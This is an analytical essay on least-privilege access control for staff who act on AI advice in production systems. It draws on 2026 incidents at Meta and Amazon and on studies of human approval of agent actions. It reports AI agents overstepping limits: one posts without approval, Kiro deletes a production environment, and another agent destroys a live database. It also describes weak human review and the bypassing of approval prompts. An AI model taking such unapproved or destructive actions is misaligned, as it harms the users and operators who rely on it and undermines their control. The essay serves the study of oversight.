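# Least privilege for humans who act on AI advice inside production systems

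## Access control and what it assumes about people

Access control is the branch of computer security that governs which people and programs may use or change which parts of a computer system. It took shape in the 1960s and 1970s, when many people shared one computer and its owners did not want them all to have the same authority. Organizations now rely on it to protect their production systems, which are the computers, databases and networks that real users depend on. Employers have long given staff access to these systems assuming they understood the changes they made. An AI now suggests some of those changes, and the person who makes them cannot always judge them.

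Suppose an engineer at an online shop is on night duty when an alert warns that the order database's disk is almost full. She mostly works on the website and knows little about the database, so she pastes the alert into an AI assistant. The assistant explains that the database is keeping old change records for a standby copy that went offline in the afternoon, and suggests a one-line command that deletes the marker for that standby. She runs the command on the live database. Within minutes the disk has free space again and the alert clears. But the deleted records included ones the standby still needed, so it can no longer catch up, and the shop has no working standby until someone rebuilds it.

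The access control system worked as designed. The engineer's account had the necessary permission, which is a right to perform a particular kind of action, such as reading or altering a database. She held it through a role, a named set of permissions for a kind of job. The shop gives everyone on the night rota the database administrator role. Granting permissions through roles is called role-based access control (RBAC). She had standing access, meaning that she held the permission all the time, whether or not a task needed it. The database looked up her account, found the permission and ran the command. The audit log records her name, the time and the command, but not her conversation with the assistant.

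The shop could have used temporary elevation, which grants someone extra permission for a stated task and lapses after a set time. It could also have used capabilities, unforgeable tokens that each let whoever presents them do specified things to one named object and nothing else. The engineer instead worked with ambient authority, permission that applies to whatever a person or program does without anyone selecting it for the particular request. Ambient authority exposes its holder to becoming a confused deputy, a party that uses its own authority for someone else's purpose. The shop could also have kept the dangerous commands behind break-glass access, emergency access that overrides the normal limits. The system logs each use, and someone reviews it afterwards.

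### Least privilege, in 1975 and now

The usual answer to how much permission the engineer should have held is least privilege, one of eight design principles that Saltzer and Schroeder listed in 1975 in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. The principles were meant for systems that hold information for many users. Nobody at the time knew how to build a large system without security flaws, so Saltzer and Schroeder offered them as a way to make flaws fewer and less serious. They thought the principles worked best as warnings, not as absolute rules.

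One of the eight principles is least privilege, which holds that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". The first reason given is that this "limits the damage that can result from an accident or error", which matters even when there is no attacker. It also leaves fewer privileged programs to interact in unintended ways, and fewer to audit when someone suspects misuse. Engineers now use the term "blast radius" for how much of a system, its data or its users one mistaken action can harm. Least privilege shrinks the blast radius but does not make the mistake less likely. If the engineer's role had allowed her to add disk space but not to delete standby markers, the standby would have survived even if the assistant's advice had been just as bad.

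Saltzer and Schroeder listed separation of privilege as its own principle and credited it to R. Needham, who described it in 1973. A lock that needs two keys is more secure than a lock that needs one, because different people, programs or organizations can hold the keys, so "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust" is enough to defeat it. Their examples were bank safe-deposit boxes and nuclear weapons that fire only when two people both give the correct command. Deception is relevant here because a wrong explanation from an assistant has much the same effect on the person who believes it, even though nobody meant to deceive her.

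The modern official wording of least privilege is in *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalog of safeguards that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2020. Its control AC-6, "Least Privilege", directs organizations to give users, and any processes that act for them, only the access they need for the tasks the organization has assigned. NIST did not change AC-6 in its August 2025 release. Optional additions to AC-6 cover periodic review of who holds which privileges and logging of privileged functions. Control AC-5 covers separation of duties. Its stated purpose is narrower than that of the two-key principle of 1975, because it covers abuse of privileges and malevolent activity but not accidents.

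By the standard of AC-6, the engineer's access passes. Repairing the database at night was her assigned task, and the task needed the permission.

### Three assumptions about the holder

The 1975 principle and the NIST control both limit permissions to what the job requires, without checking how well the person understands the job. In practice, access control assumes that whoever holds a permission knows what the action does, intends its result, and can answer for it. Neither text lists these assumptions, but they follow from what the controls check and leave unchecked.

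In Saltzer and Schroeder's model of protection, access doesn't depend on what a person understands. They pictured a wall with a door and a guard, who demands a match between something he knows and something the visitor possesses. A password or an entry on a list can supply the match. Their principle of complete mediation requires every access to every object to be checked for authority. Their glossary does leave room for human judgment by including a "prescript", a rule that someone must follow before gaining access, but that judgment concerns whether the person needs access, and the purpose is to discourage abuse. They also worried about users' mistakes, though mainly mistakes in applying the protection mechanisms themselves, such as incorrectly specifying who may see a file.

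The paper's assumption about intent shows in its definition of a violation, which requires that information leak, change or become unavailable against the wishes of whoever controls it. The paper excludes features "usable only for mistake prevention" from its definition of protection because they do not stop a determined user. That was a sensible boundary for a paper about keeping people out, but it fits the night engineer badly. She ran one authorized command to free disk space and unintentionally lost the standby as well. NIST comes closer to her case in its addition on logging, which names unintentional misuse by authorized users as a serious concern. However, the remedy it offers is a log, which helps only after the command has run.

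Access control also relies on accountability. Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary defines a "principal" as the entity to which a system grants authorizations, and "thus the unit of accountability". The audit log likewise ties each action to a name, and the organization assumes that the named person can explain the action. The log correctly identifies the engineer, and she can say that the disk was filling up. But she cannot say why deleting the marker was a better choice than enlarging the disk, except by pointing to the assistant.

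### Lack of know-how as an unwritten limit

The assumption about knowledge caused little trouble for decades, probably because people rarely used permissions they did not know how to use. The engineer had been able to delete standby markers since she joined the night rota, but without an assistant she would probably not have known they existed. She would have phoned a database specialist or spent an hour with the manual, and either would have brought some knowledge to the decision before she ran the command.

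Saltzer and Schroeder noted that in some applications "a lack of knowledge about computers" might protect stored information well enough without any special mechanism, and they listed "contracts, ignorance, or barbed wire fences" among the outside means that could provide part of the protection. They were writing about people who should not reach the information at all, so applying the point to staff with legitimate access goes beyond their argument. Their principle of open design shows why such a limit is fragile. They argued that a mechanism should not depend on attackers' ignorance of how it works, because secrecy about a widely distributed system does not last. An employee's ignorance of what her own permissions allow is no more reliable as a limit, since nobody set it or wrote it down, and nobody can keep it in place.

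*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) observes that organizations rarely achieve least privilege in practice, and that excess authority persists because its holders never exercise most of it. It cites a 2023 Microsoft analysis in which accounts across several cloud services used only 1% of their permissions. This indirect evidence shows that the stock of unused permissions is large, but not why they went unused. Many were surely permissions that nobody needed, rather than ones that nobody knew how to use.

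Roles are one reason people have more access than their tasks require. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, describes roles as a compromise that organizations made because setting people's access task by task was not feasible. His experiment gives a rough measure of the excess. He wrote 600 tasks for a fictional company with six departments, labeled each with the permissions it required out of a possible fifteen, and weighted the permissions by how dangerous they were. On the 100 tasks he held back for testing, limits set by department removed 27.9% of the weighted total, compared with granting everything. Adding a program that read each task description and predicted the permissions it needed raised that to 84.4%, but this overstates the benefit, because the combined system also withheld at least one necessary permission in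 23% of the tasks. Although the tasks were synthetic and meant for AI agents, a role that fits a whole department evidently grants much more access than any single task needs. Human staff left that extra access unused partly because they lacked the know-how to use it.

AI advice removes that limit without changing any permissions. An engineer who starts using an assistant keeps the same account and files no access request, so nobody has to approve or refuse one. One of the additions to AC-6 deals with a similar problem in software. NIST warns that a program running at a higher privilege level than its user may indirectly give that user "greater privileges than assigned". AI advice leaves the assigned privileges unchanged but enables the person to use far more of them.

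A periodic review could miss this. NIST lists changes in technology among the reasons why the need for a privilege may change, so an organization could reasonably treat the arrival of AI assistants as grounds for a review. But the reviewer checks whether people still need their privileges. Staff on the night rota need the database permissions as much as before, so a reviewer who follows NIST's wording would renew them.

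Before AI assistants, lack of knowledge was an imperfect limit on what staff did with their access. Staff copied commands from web forums, and some did damage with them. Ignorance also kept people from making urgent, safe repairs. An assistant that explains a database well may leave the engineer better informed than a half-remembered manual would. But assistants also make it much easier to get from a question to a command that will run. Readers usually had to adapt a forum post to their own systems, which took some understanding. An assistant can fill in the right names and provide a command ready to paste.

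### Advised and proposed actions

Three arrangements are easy to confuse because an AI works out what to do in all of them. They differ in whose authority is used to carry it out.

The night engineer's command was an advised action, which is a change that a person makes with their own access because an AI suggested it. The request reached the database under her identity alone. There have been real cases of advised actions at Meta and Amazon.

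In a proposed action, an AI agent makes the change itself once a person approves it. A coding agent, for instance, may display a command and wait for a yes or no before running it. The agent may use access delegated by the user or have an identity of its own, as Parkinson and colleagues explain, but in both cases the person only approves or rejects the change.

An AI can also act alone, within limits that someone set beforehand. The permission systems that Noyan and Parkinson and colleagues propose are meant for agents and restrict what the agent itself can access. They don't limit an advised action, where the AI may have no access to restrict. The wording of AC-6 has a similar gap. It covers "processes acting on behalf of users", which includes both kinds of agents. The engineer was more like a user acting on the output of a process, and AC-6 treats her like any other user.

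Much of the measured evidence about human judgment comes from actions that an AI proposes for approval, because software can count responses to approval prompts. An action that a person takes on AI advice looks like any other command in the log. Parkinson and colleagues cite one such count, published by Anthropic in March 2026, which found that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of permission prompts. This figure can't be used to calculate the catch rate, the share of harmful actions that a reviewer stops before they run, because it doesn't include how many of the requests were harmful. If nearly all of them were harmless, approving 93% could even be too strict, but one would also expect a rate like this from automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice even when other information contradicts it.

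Results about approvals also need adjustment before they apply to advised actions. Someone who pastes a command has to open the right system and put the command in the right place, which gives them a few more chances to notice that something is wrong. But they went looking for the advice, often under pressure, and no confirmation prompt interrupts them. It is not obvious which effect is larger.

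## Incidents in which staff followed AI advice

In March 2026, an employee at Meta and another at Amazon each used their own access to do what an AI tool had advised, and the mistakes spread well beyond their own work. Press reports and company statements make the order of events fairly clear, but neither company has published a technical account of what the employee changed, so any conclusion about the permissions involved is an inference.

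### Meta, March 2026

A Meta employee posted a technical question on an internal forum, and a software engineer asked one of the company's in-house AI agents to analyze it. The agent then posted an answer on the forum without the engineer's approval. According to The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026), only the engineer should have seen that answer. The answer was wrong, and after an employee acted on it, other employees could open company and user data they were not authorized to see for almost two hours. Meta rated the incident SEV1, the second-highest level on its severity scale. The Information first reported the incident, using internal messages and an incident report from Meta.

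The accounts differ on small points. ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent* puts the exposure at more than two hours. None of the reports makes clear whether the employee who followed the advice had also asked the question. Meta said that nobody had mishandled user data, and according to The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta*, it had no evidence that anyone had exploited the access.

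The agent overstepped by posting in public. But Meta's spokesperson, Tracy Clayton, told The Verge that it took no other technical action, so the change that exposed the data was made by staff following its advice. Requiring approval for the agent's posts might not have helped much, because the engineer would have had to spot the error in the answer. The Verge could not establish whether the engineer had meant to post the answer anyway.

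Meta has not said what the employee changed. Because the change let colleagues see data they were not allowed to see, the employee probably had permission either to change who could read the data or to copy it to a place with looser rules. Such a permission is riskier than it looks, because one person's mistake changes what many other people can do. Limiting the data that the employee could personally read would have made no difference.

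A limit on widening access probably would have prevented or reduced the exposure. The system could have listed everyone who was about to gain access and held the change until a second person approved it. Or Meta could have let the employee change access only for their own team, so the same bad advice would have exposed the data to only a handful of people. Both suggestions apply if the employee edited access rules directly. If the exposure was a side effect of some other change, such as a restart with default settings, the system would have needed to check the result of the change, not just the type of command.

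### Amazon's retail site, March 2026

*Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) summarizes Financial Times reporting that Amazon's shopping site had four high-severity incidents in a single week in early March. In the worst of them, on March 5, customers could not check out or see prices for about six hours. Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day 'code safety reset' after outages* cites other outlets' figures of about 120,000 lost orders from an outage on March 2 and 6.3 million from the one on March 5.

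In a public rebuttal of the Financial Times, Amazon said that one of that week's incidents began when an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. It said that none of the incidents involved code written by AI. The rebuttal is the only public account of how the incident happened, and Amazon did not say which outage it was, what the advice was or which system the engineer changed, so nobody outside the company can attribute the 6.3 million lost orders to the advice. Amazon blamed the six-hour outage on a faulty software deployment, which may or may not have been the same event.

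The mistake began earlier in the process at Amazon than at Meta, with a wiki page that was presumably correct when someone wrote it but had since become outdated. An engineer who opened the page might have noticed an old date or the name of a retired system, but those warning signs can disappear when a tool restates the page as advice. Amazon said it had since updated its internal guidance, which should help with that page and perhaps others like it.

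Amazon said more about why the damage spread, explaining that its systems had allowed a user error "to have broader impact than it should have". The engineer could presumably change a large part of the shop in one step. If so, a rule that sent each change to a small share of servers first would probably have contained the damage, however bad the advice was. A permission that covered only the engineer's own service might have done the same. This is again inference, since the damage could have spread through dependencies between parts of the site, in which case a narrower permission would have helped less.

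#### The dispute over AI's part

Amazon wrote the rebuttal in response to the Financial Times article *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, which quoted a briefing note for a meeting of Amazon's retail engineers. The note described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius" and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among their characteristics. Roytburg, citing the Financial Times, which had seen both versions of the note, wrote that someone deleted the reference to AI before the meeting. Amazon may have removed it because it was embarrassing or because it was wrong.

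Amazon replied that only one of the incidents had involved AI tools in any way. Its claim and the note's could both be true, because they cover different periods. According to Roytburg, the note described a pattern going back to the third quarter of 2025. Amazon was counting only the few outages that the meeting reviewed, all from about one week.

Accounts also differ on what Amazon did next. According to the Financial Times, Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge, wrote in the note that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to sign off AI-assisted changes. Amazon denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools. But several outlets, citing internal documents, reported a 90-day "code safety reset" covering roughly 335 systems that directly affect shoppers, such as ordering and payments. In Canadian Occupational Safety's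 summary of those reports, engineers obtain extra approvals, document their changes and pass automated reliability checks.

These reports fit Amazon's denial if the reset depended on which system an engineer was changing rather than where the idea for the change came from. Such an approval rule would also be much easier to enforce, since a company can see which system a command touches but not whether an assistant suggested it. However, this reading does not explain Treadwell's reported sentence. Perhaps Amazon dropped the plan, or the note described it loosely.

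### AWS Cost Explorer, December 2025

In a slightly earlier case at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud-computing business, an AI agent reportedly made the change itself, so the case belongs in a different category from the other two, although it is often grouped with them. In mid-December 2025, Cost Explorer, a tool that shows AWS customers their spending, went down in one region in mainland China. Four people told the Financial Times that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make changes, and that Kiro had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". They said the interruption lasted 13 hours.

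Techzine's *AI tools AWS cause hours of disruption to cloud systems* reports that, according to employees, Amazon treated its AI tools as an extension of the person operating them and gave the tools that person's permissions. The employees also said the engineers had not needed a second person's approval for changes that would normally require it.

In its first rebuttal, in February 2026, Amazon blamed "user error", specifically "misconfigured access controls". It said that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action, that the event affected one service in one of its 39 regions, and that no customers had contacted it about the interruption. A spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer was using a role "with broader permissions than expected" and that Kiro asks for authorization before acting unless users configure it otherwise.

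Amazon did not say whether the engineer approved the deletion or had turned the prompts off. A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent work "without intervention", which suggests that nobody approved the deletion. It was a proposed action if the engineer did approve it, and otherwise the agent acted alone, but nobody carried out the change by hand on the AI's advice in either case.

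The employees and Amazon hardly disagree about permissions. The employees said that the agent had the engineer's permissions, and Amazon said that the engineer's role was too broad. Together these statements imply that the role included permission to delete a production environment and that the agent could use that permission. If Amazon had set up the role as it intended, the deletion would presumably have failed, preventing the outage. The case gives little support to the idea that AI calls for new permission rules, because ordinary least privilege, properly applied, would have been enough. Amazon nevertheless added safeguards afterwards, including mandatory peer review for production access.

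Amazon and the employees disagreed about how many incidents there had been. The employees described at least one more outage, involving Q Developer, an Amazon chatbot for programmers. Amazon first said that this incident had not affected a "customer facing AWS service", and later called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". The two replies are consistent only if an outage that customers never notice does not count as affecting AWS.

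Neither side is neutral. The employees were anonymous, and some were skeptical of the tools. Amazon sells Kiro by subscription and had set a target of 80% weekly use among its developers, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, so it had a commercial reason to blame a badly configured role. But that explanation also put the fault in Amazon's own access controls, an uncomfortable admission for a cloud provider.

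As a remedy, AWS could have given Kiro narrower permissions than the engineer had. At Meta, and apparently at Amazon's retail site, a person made the change, so narrowing the AI's own access to production would not have prevented the harm.

### Was it user error?

Meta and Amazon both defended their AI tools by pointing to the human involved. The Verge reported Meta's argument that a person could also have posted bad advice, and quoted Clayton as saying the incident would not have happened "had the engineer that acted on that known better, or did other checks." Amazon blamed user error in both of its statements.

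Colleagues often give each other wrong answers, and outdated wiki pages misled engineers long before AI tools read them. According to Techzine, Amazon said there was no evidence that errors were more frequent with AI tools, and nobody has published a comparison that shows otherwise. But Amazon is far better placed than anyone else to make that comparison, so the lack of public evidence is weak support for either side.

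The Verge replied to Meta that a human might have tested the answer further, or thought harder, before sharing it. People who answer questions on a forum mostly believe they know the answer, whereas Meta's agent answered because an engineer had asked it to. Agents might plausibly give more wrong answers for this reason, though an agent that answers more questions may also give more right ones.

As part of the defense, Clayton also pointed out that a disclaimer marked the post as automated and that the employee's own reply in the thread showed they knew this. The employee still followed the advice, so the warning did not prevent the harm. One case cannot show how well such labels work in general, but it is a reason not to rely on labels in place of access limits.

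The larger problem with Meta's defense is that it addresses blame, while permissions determine how much damage a mistake can do. If Meta is right that a colleague could have given the same bad advice, then the employee's access was already too broad, or too lightly checked, before the agent posted anything. The remark about having "known better" repeats the assumption that people understand what they do with their permissions, but someone who takes an answer from a forum probably went there because they lack that understanding.

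Amazon's March statement is more useful than Meta's because it separates the mistake from its consequences. Amazon said that an engineer made an error and that its systems let the error spread too far. Only the spread is a reason to change anyone's permissions, and it is what least privilege was meant to limit. Calling an incident a user error is therefore not an argument against tighter limits.

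Amazon also claimed that the cause was "unrelated to AI". That is harder to accept, because by Amazon's own account the engineer was following inaccurate advice from an AI tool. The claim makes sense only if the missing limit was the cause and the advice just prompted the mistake.

These two incidents do not prove that tighter limits would have been better overall. Broad permissions let engineers repair an outage in minutes, and two incidents are not enough to tell how often that speed prevented something worse. An organization that blocked every change capable of causing harm would also get very little done.

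### Other possible cases in 2026

The largest candidate came in November 2026. AI models had been finding software flaws so quickly that companies were rushing to install fixes before attackers could use the flaws. Forlini (2026) reported in *A failure of implementation* that a spokesperson for US Senator Mark Warner's team linked botched fixes to outages at several banks and to the failure of an internal communications system at the National Security Agency. Bank of America, Wells Fargo and JPMorgan Chase all had outages that week. A month earlier, Bank of America had disclosed that it was using 3,000 of its own staff and 1,000 contractors to patch flaws that an Anthropic model had exposed.

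Forlini found it unclear what information the AI gave the people who applied the fixes, so these may not have been advised actions. If a tool recommended a particular fix and an engineer installed it, advised actions took place on a very large scale. If the tool only reported a flaw and people designed the fix themselves, they were acting on an AI's warning but not on its instructions. Amit Shah, who runs InstaLILY AI, described something close to the first situation, saying that the person approving a patch "sees a recommendation, not the systems it touches".

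Tighter permissions are harder to justify for the patches. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance told Forlini that staff did not always have time to test each update fully, because there were so many and attackers could exploit known flaws. Requiring full tests first might have prevented some of the outages, but it would also have left flaws open for longer. Nothing in the public accounts suggests that an hour's delay would have mattered at Meta.

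A better-documented case from earlier in the year falls just outside the category. The engineer Alexey Grigorev was updating a website with the coding agent Claude Code and Terraform, a program that creates and removes cloud infrastructure to match a written plan. He had changed laptops without moving his Terraform setup across, so Terraform treated the live site as nonexistent and began building a duplicate. Grigorev noticed and stopped it. He then told the agent to identify the duplicates, intending to delete only those. The agent reported that it had found them and was deleting them. "That sounded correct," he wrote in an account that the AI Incident Database reproduces. The deletion destroyed the live site, including a database with years of course data (Nolan, 2026, *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*).

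Grigorev recovered the data with help from AWS. The agent ran the commands, so this was not an advised action, but his role resembled that of someone following advice. He caught the first problem, then a few minutes later accepted a plausible explanation without checking it. He later wrote that he had "over-relied on the AI agent" by letting it make the changes from start to finish. If deleting the live database had required a separate permission that the agent's session lacked, the data would have been protected even if his judgment had been no better.

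### What incident data leaves out

The most important missing number is how many advised actions went well. Without it, nobody can calculate how often following AI advice leads to harm, or compare that rate with the one for advice from colleagues. Companies publish successes, but they tend to measure something else. *How We Debug 1000s of Databases with AI* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes a system at the software company Databricks that explains problems in thousands of databases and recommends next steps to engineers. It reports that the system cut investigation time by up to 90%. Someone deciding on permissions would also want to know how many of the system's recommendations engineers followed, and how many of those did damage.

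Harmful advice that someone catches in time is even less visible. David Loker, an executive at the code-review company CodeRabbit, told Nolan that an assistant had written valid-looking code based on false assumptions about his company's systems. The code would have taken down the production database, but it never ran, so there was no outage to report. The case is public only because Loker mentioned it to a journalist.

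The harmful cases that become public are a selective sample. The Meta incident and both Amazon disputes reached the press through leaked documents or anonymous employees, which favors large companies that reporters already follow. A small firm whose engineer pastes in a bad command will probably fix the problem without telling anyone. Detailed accounts are rare even from large companies, and The Stack observed that AWS publishes a full public analysis of only about one incident a year.

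Public incident databases depend on the same press coverage. The entry for Meta in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1471* (2026) relies only on The Verge's article. The entry dates the incident to March 18, although The Information and The Verge both placed it in the week before they published.

The OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs an AI incident monitor whose AI-generated summaries blur the distinction between an AI acting on its own and a person acting on its advice. *Meta AI Agent Causes Unauthorized Data Exposure in Sev 1 Security Incident* (2026) says the agent gave bad advice and "acted without approval", but omits the employee who made the change. *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026) says the tool, Kiro, made "unauthorized changes", while Amazon's complaint was that the engineer's role had too many permissions.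 A researcher who sorted incidents by these summaries would count Meta's as an autonomous action and conclude that actions taken on AI advice rarely cause trouble.

Surveys cover many more organizations, but most are about AI-written code. That code usually passes through testing and release before it does any harm, whereas a command that someone pastes into a live system takes effect at once. Nolan cites an analysis by CodeRabbit of 470 proposed changes to open-source projects, in which AI-written code had about 1.7 times as many problems as human-written code. The analysis measured code quality, so it can't be used to predict whether an engineer with a broad role will run a bad command.

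The closest figure comes from a survey of 300 senior engineering leaders at large US and UK companies, conducted in July and August 2026 by Undo, a company that sells debugging software. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that 81% said their organization had had a production incident or outage linked to AI coding tools in the previous six months. Large companies make so many changes that at least one such incident is unsurprising, and Undo has an interest in the result. More relevant to advised actions, 93% said that an AI hallucination, meaning a confident but false output, had led to a wrong diagnosis of a problem's cause. The figure does not show how many of those diagnoses led someone to change a live system, or what permissions that person had.

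## How often people catch a harmful action before it runs

At Meta and at Amazon's retail site, the last check on the change was the judgment of the employee who made it. Incident records rarely include the times when that check works, but researchers can measure how often it does by planting harmful actions in experiments and counting how many people stop them. In most of these experiments, people review proposed actions or do simpler tasks in which they accept or reject an AI's answer.

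### Anthropic's test of people against a classifier

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the most direct test. It compares two ways of catching the same dangerous commands in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Claude Code has traditionally asked users to approve commands before it runs them. In a newer setting called auto mode, an AI model called a classifier decides whether to block each action.

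Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew someone was evaluating them, but not that the study was about their approvals. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a "clearly dangerous command" in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm because only the text on the screen had changed.

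The testers refused 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 of them (89%). The testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

Testers rarely caught harmful commands that the classifier missed. They refused only 6 commands that the classifier had allowed, while the classifier blocked 800 that a tester had approved. It follows that both stopped 137 commands and neither stopped 110. Requiring a tester's approval as well as the classifier's would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

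Anthropic did not define "clearly dangerous" or give examples, so outsiders can't judge how obvious the danger was. If it was obvious, subtler harm, such as the loss of the night engineer's standby database, would presumably get past even more people. But the testers had little to lose, because they were working on someone else's code in a disposable environment. An engineer about to change her employer's live database has more reason to read the prompt. These differences would have opposite effects, so 13.6% is a poor estimate of how production staff would do. It does show that a person's approval can be a very weak check even when the danger is visible in the command.

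The decline over a session also has more than one possible explanation. Anthropic did not say whether it randomly assigned testers to see the dangerous command early or late. If the assignment was not random, hurried testers, who get through more prompts, may account for some of the drop. Fatigue is still more likely to be the main cause, and researchers have begun to model it.

Anthropic, which sells Claude Code, published the results to explain why it was making auto mode the default on most of its subscription plans. It did not report how many harmless commands the classifier blocked in the same test, and a classifier that blocked everything would score 100%. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, does report such a figure for a sample of 10,000 real actions from the company's own staff, in which the classifier blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. The classifier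 also missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone further than the user authorized. Some of those cases were found because an employee had refused the action, so they can't be used to compare the classifier with people.

Data from real use are consistent with the experiment but are weaker evidence. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and used a model to grade the harm in each. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, on the level of deleting rows from a production database, occurred in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions in auto mode. However, users choose their own mode, and those who approve actions manually may be doing riskier work.

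Despite these results, Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. That advice makes sense if people review such changes far more carefully than the testers did, or if their review is in addition to the classifier's. Nothing in the published data shows that people are more careful with these changes.

### What people do with permission prompts

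Anthropic reported in August that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% it reported in March. It did not explain the rise, which could reflect habit, a better agent or a change in who uses the product. The approval rate does not measure how often users catch harmful actions. The testers refused dangerous commands over four times as often as ordinary users refuse prompts in general, which suggests that at least some testers were reading the commands.

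The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code shows them before starting a task. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people look more carefully at some kinds of request than at others. Plans presumably come up less often than command prompts and are easier to read. The figure shows that users engage with plans, but people reject plans for many reasons, such as preferring a different approach, so it doesn't measure how often they catch harmful ones.

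Many users set up ways to avoid approval prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts bypassed. In effect, these users gave the agent standing access because being asked each time was a nuisance. A company that adds prompts to its production tools should expect its staff to look for similar shortcuts.

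In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners who use AI agents about how they handle permission requests. They then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. In the survey, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skim them and 20.6% approve by default (the answers overlap slightly). A third said they had become less careful over time.

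About 77% of respondents also said they check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more closely, and 64% said they do so when a request is unexpected. If that is accurate, people might catch far more destructive commands than their overall approval rate suggests. However, Anthropic's testers mostly approved a command that was supposed to be plainly destructive or otherwise dangerous. People probably overstate how careful they are, and the survey relied on volunteers, some recruited through online forums about AI agents. Pressure also changes how carefully people check. One interviewee who had three hours to deliver something described deciding to test whether the output worked without reading any of it.

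The answers about understanding differ even more. In the survey, 73.0% said they fully understood what their agents do, whereas almost half of the interviewees described partial understanding or none. Salerno and colleagues warn against comparing the two groups directly, because survey respondents picked from a list and interviewees answered in their own words. This may partly explain the difference, since someone who has to describe how a tool works may discover gaps in their understanding that they would not notice when ticking a box. That is a reason to be wary of any permission that depends on staff declaring that they understand a change.

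Even a careful reader may not have enough information to catch a harmful action. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, analyzed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing their access to files, and found that failures of user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had let actions run without looking at them. In 31, the prompt was uninformative, and some involved both problems. For instance, a prompt to run a project's setup script displays a routine command, but approving it authorizes whatever code the script contains. Because the collection contains only failures and known weaknesses, it can't show how often review succeeds.

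### Rules that people write in advance

If people judge badly when a prompt interrupts them, they might do better by deciding beforehand what to allow. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people from outside the software industry, who supervised an AI agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Everyone was assigned the same tasks, which required 11 of the actions, such as booking a ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach because they went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or permanently deleting an old timesheet.

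Some participants had to approve or refuse every action. Others had help from a model, which let eight of the required actions through and referred every other action, including all the actions that overreached, to the participant. The remaining 35 participants first wrote rules by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and opening private information.

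People who wrote rules blocked the least overreach, about 40%, compared with 60% for those who decided on every action and 54% for those who had help from the model. After statistical adjustment, the rule-writers trailed those who decided on every action by 20.1 percentage points and those who had help from the model by 14.5, although the smaller gap was no longer reliable once Yan corrected for the number of comparisons.

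Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so they still had to decide when the agent tried to act. Their "never" rules blocked 31 overreach actions, and their "allow" rules let 15 through. The "ask" rules produced 199 prompts about overreach, and participants approved 133 of them.

The popularity of "ask" only partly explains the result, because the participants who decided on every action were prompted about all seven overreach actions and still blocked more. They approved 40% of the overreach they saw, while the rule-writers approved 67% of what they saw. If the rule-writers had refused as often, they would have blocked about 61% of the overreach, roughly the same as the participants who decided on every action. Yan's experiment doesn't show why the rule-writers were more lenient. Perhaps having written rules made them feel they had already dealt with the risk. Participants in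 all three groups reported a strong sense of control.

Every action involving private information in the experiment was overreach, so a rule of "never" would have stopped them all without blocking anything the tasks required. Only 10 of the 35 rule-writers chose it, which is understandable because they didn't know what the agent would try to do. For other kinds of action, "never" blocked 11 actions that the tasks required.

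A company can require staff to confirm deletions in production, or it can withhold permission to delete. Confirmation relies on the person's judgment at that moment, so it can't stop more harmful deletions than the person catches. Withholding permission works regardless of that judgment, but it will sometimes block a necessary repair.

Yan's participants who decided on every action blocked 60% of the overreach, while Anthropic's testers caught only 13.6% of the dangerous commands. Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, including the data, recipient or amount involved, and participants saw at most 18 of them. Overreach was also common, at seven actions in 18, whereas Anthropic planted one dangerous command in a session that could include dozens of harmless ones. The studies differ in too many ways to tell which of these differences mattered most, but a company can influence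 several of them, for example by showing fewer prompts or by describing effects instead of commands.

### Automation bias

One reason people approve harmful actions is automation bias, which leads to two kinds of error. Following earlier research, *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) defines an error of commission as acting on wrong advice, and an error of omission as failing to act because the system raised no alert.

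The night engineer's mistake had elements of both. She ran a command she shouldn't have run, and she didn't check whether the standby could recover without the deleted records, because the assistant hadn't mentioned the problem. A narrower permission could have blocked the command, but it could not have made her check the standby.

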